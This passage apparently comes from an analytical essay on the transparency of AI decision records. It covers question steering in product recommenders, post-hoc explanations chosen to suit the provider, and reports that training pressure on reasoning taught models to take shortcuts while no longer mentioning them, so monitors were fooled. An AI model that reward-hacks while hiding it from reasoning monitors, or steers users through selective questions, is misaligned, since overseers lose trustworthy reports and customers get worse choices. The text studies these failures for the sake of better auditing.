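The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both products have the same battery life, so answering "battery life" would not help the recommender choose between them, while "comfort" favours B. The question omits the feature on which A is stronger. Suppose a customer's true weights are 0.68 for that feature, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. The customer truthfully answers "comfort" and gets B, which is worth 0.525 to them after a small adjustment for price, when A would have been worth 0.760. Another customer with the first two weights swapped would give the same answer and B would suit them well, so nobody reading the conversation could tell the two customers apart.

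Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. The change made the result worse for the synthetic user in 12 cases and better in none. Telling the assistant only that the platform would benefit from a particular sale changed no choices. Li's experiment shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not that shops do it or that models start doing it without being told to.

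A list of weights would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly show that the customer ranked comfort above battery life and that the recommender gave comfort more weight. When Li had another model review 20 of these conversations, the reviewer found every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, including five that were clearly poor for the customer. But it also noted in all 20 that the question did not cover the important trade-off. A decision record should therefore include the questions the agent asked and mark any criterion on which the options differ but the customer gave no preference.

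### True explanations chosen for a purpose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argue that explaining a model's decisions after the fact can't achieve the transparency the law seeks when the provider and the recipient of the explanation have conflicting interests. People usually demand explanations in such situations, as when a bank refuses them a loan. Different explanation methods, or different settings of the same method, give different explanations of the same decision, and there is often no agreed way to say which is correct. The provider can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and the recipient has no good way to object.

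The supplier table shows that this can happen even when everyone agrees on the weights. To explain why A won, the buyer has to compare it with something:

| Weighted difference | Price | Reliability | Warranty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| A minus C | +1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

A beat B on reliability and C on price. A company can publish the comparison with B to look careful, or the one with C to look thrifty, without giving any false figures. A lender can shape its explanation in the same way by choosing which average to compare an applicant with.

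Bordt and colleagues are right about free-form explanations, but the problem is smaller when the explanation has to answer a question that someone else chose. If the question is why B lost, only the comparison with B is relevant. Operators should choose the method and the comparison before they know the outcome, for instance by always comparing the winner with the closest rival. The affected person or an auditor should also be able to request other comparisons. Neither rule helps if the underlying ratings are biased, so the auditor still needs access to them.

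### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A record can become less accurate without anyone intending to deceive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

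Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on a run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning might have thought the problem was going away.

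If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate as those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore greatly overstated any improvement.

The model could reduce a penalty on its reasoning either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, the amount of shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop writing about shortcuts. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

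In an earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs. But they warned that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

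An operator can create similar pressure without training anything. Suppose list order decides 40 of every 100 recommendations, and the agent discloses this in 20 of them. The operator finds those disclosures embarrassing and adds a filter that discards any recommendation containing one and reruns the agent until the rationale doesn't mention list order. List order now decides 25% of the recommendations that customers see (20 of the 80 that would have passed the filter the first time). That is down from 40%, but the rationales no longer contain any evidence of the bias that remains.

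For this reason, disclosure itself should not be penalized. When an agent admits that it chose A because A came first in a list, the operator should treat the admission as a fault report and shuffle the list. If the agent admits that it refused a loan because of the applicant's religion, the operator must stop that decision and repair the agent, and should not train it to leave out the admission. The operator should then test the agent's choices to check whether the repair worked, since the absence of further admissions proves very little. The same applies to people. A company that judges its teams by how few improper influences their agents report will get fewer reports, and so will a regulator that punishes only the influences that companies disclose.

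Some training on explanations can still help. Plunkett and colleagues made models' reports more accurate by training them on the correct weights for other decisions. That training rewarded reports that matched independently measured weights, so a model couldn't do well by leaving out an unwelcome one.

### What to show users, reviewers and auditors

A user who has to act on the recommendation needs a short account that is easy to check. For the supplier choice, it could fit on one screen:

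- the recommendation, its margin over the closest rival and the main reason that rival might be better
- links to the offers and clauses behind the decisive ratings
- any option that dropped out because of a limit on the search
- any payment or instruction that favours a particular supplier
- any relevant preference that the agent assumed without asking

That screen should not show the full chain of thought, because it is tiring to read and there is little evidence that it helps. The user should still be able to ask for more. The short version may not be enough where the law gives someone a right to an explanation.

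A reviewer who approves important decisions should see the evidence for and against each serious option before seeing the recommendation. Asking the reviewer to write down a provisional choice first would also help show that the review was independent. The benefits are likely to be modest. Miller cites experiments in which making people decide before they saw the AI's advice slightly reduced over-reliance but didn't significantly improve their performance, and participants liked this approach least. Deciding first makes sense for a large contract or a treatment with serious risks, but hardly for hundreds of small purchases a day.

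An auditor needs details that would overwhelm other readers: the complete context with the operator's instructions, the questions the agent asked, the full candidate log, the raw reasoning where the provider will release it, and the results of reruns. The auditor should also see rationales that a filter rejected, because they may contain admissions that customers never saw.

Operators should test the user's screen on real readers before relying on it. *Graphionale* (2026) is a good model for such a test. Its participants answered 15 questions, saw a rationale after each answer and could then change it. Five of the rationales were for wrong answers. A purchasing team could do the same with old contracts, including some for which the agent recommended a supplier that later failed. To reliably detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, the operator would need about 385 judgements of wrong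 advice for each version of the screen, and more if each person makes several. That is roughly four times as many as Palod and colleagues had in each group.
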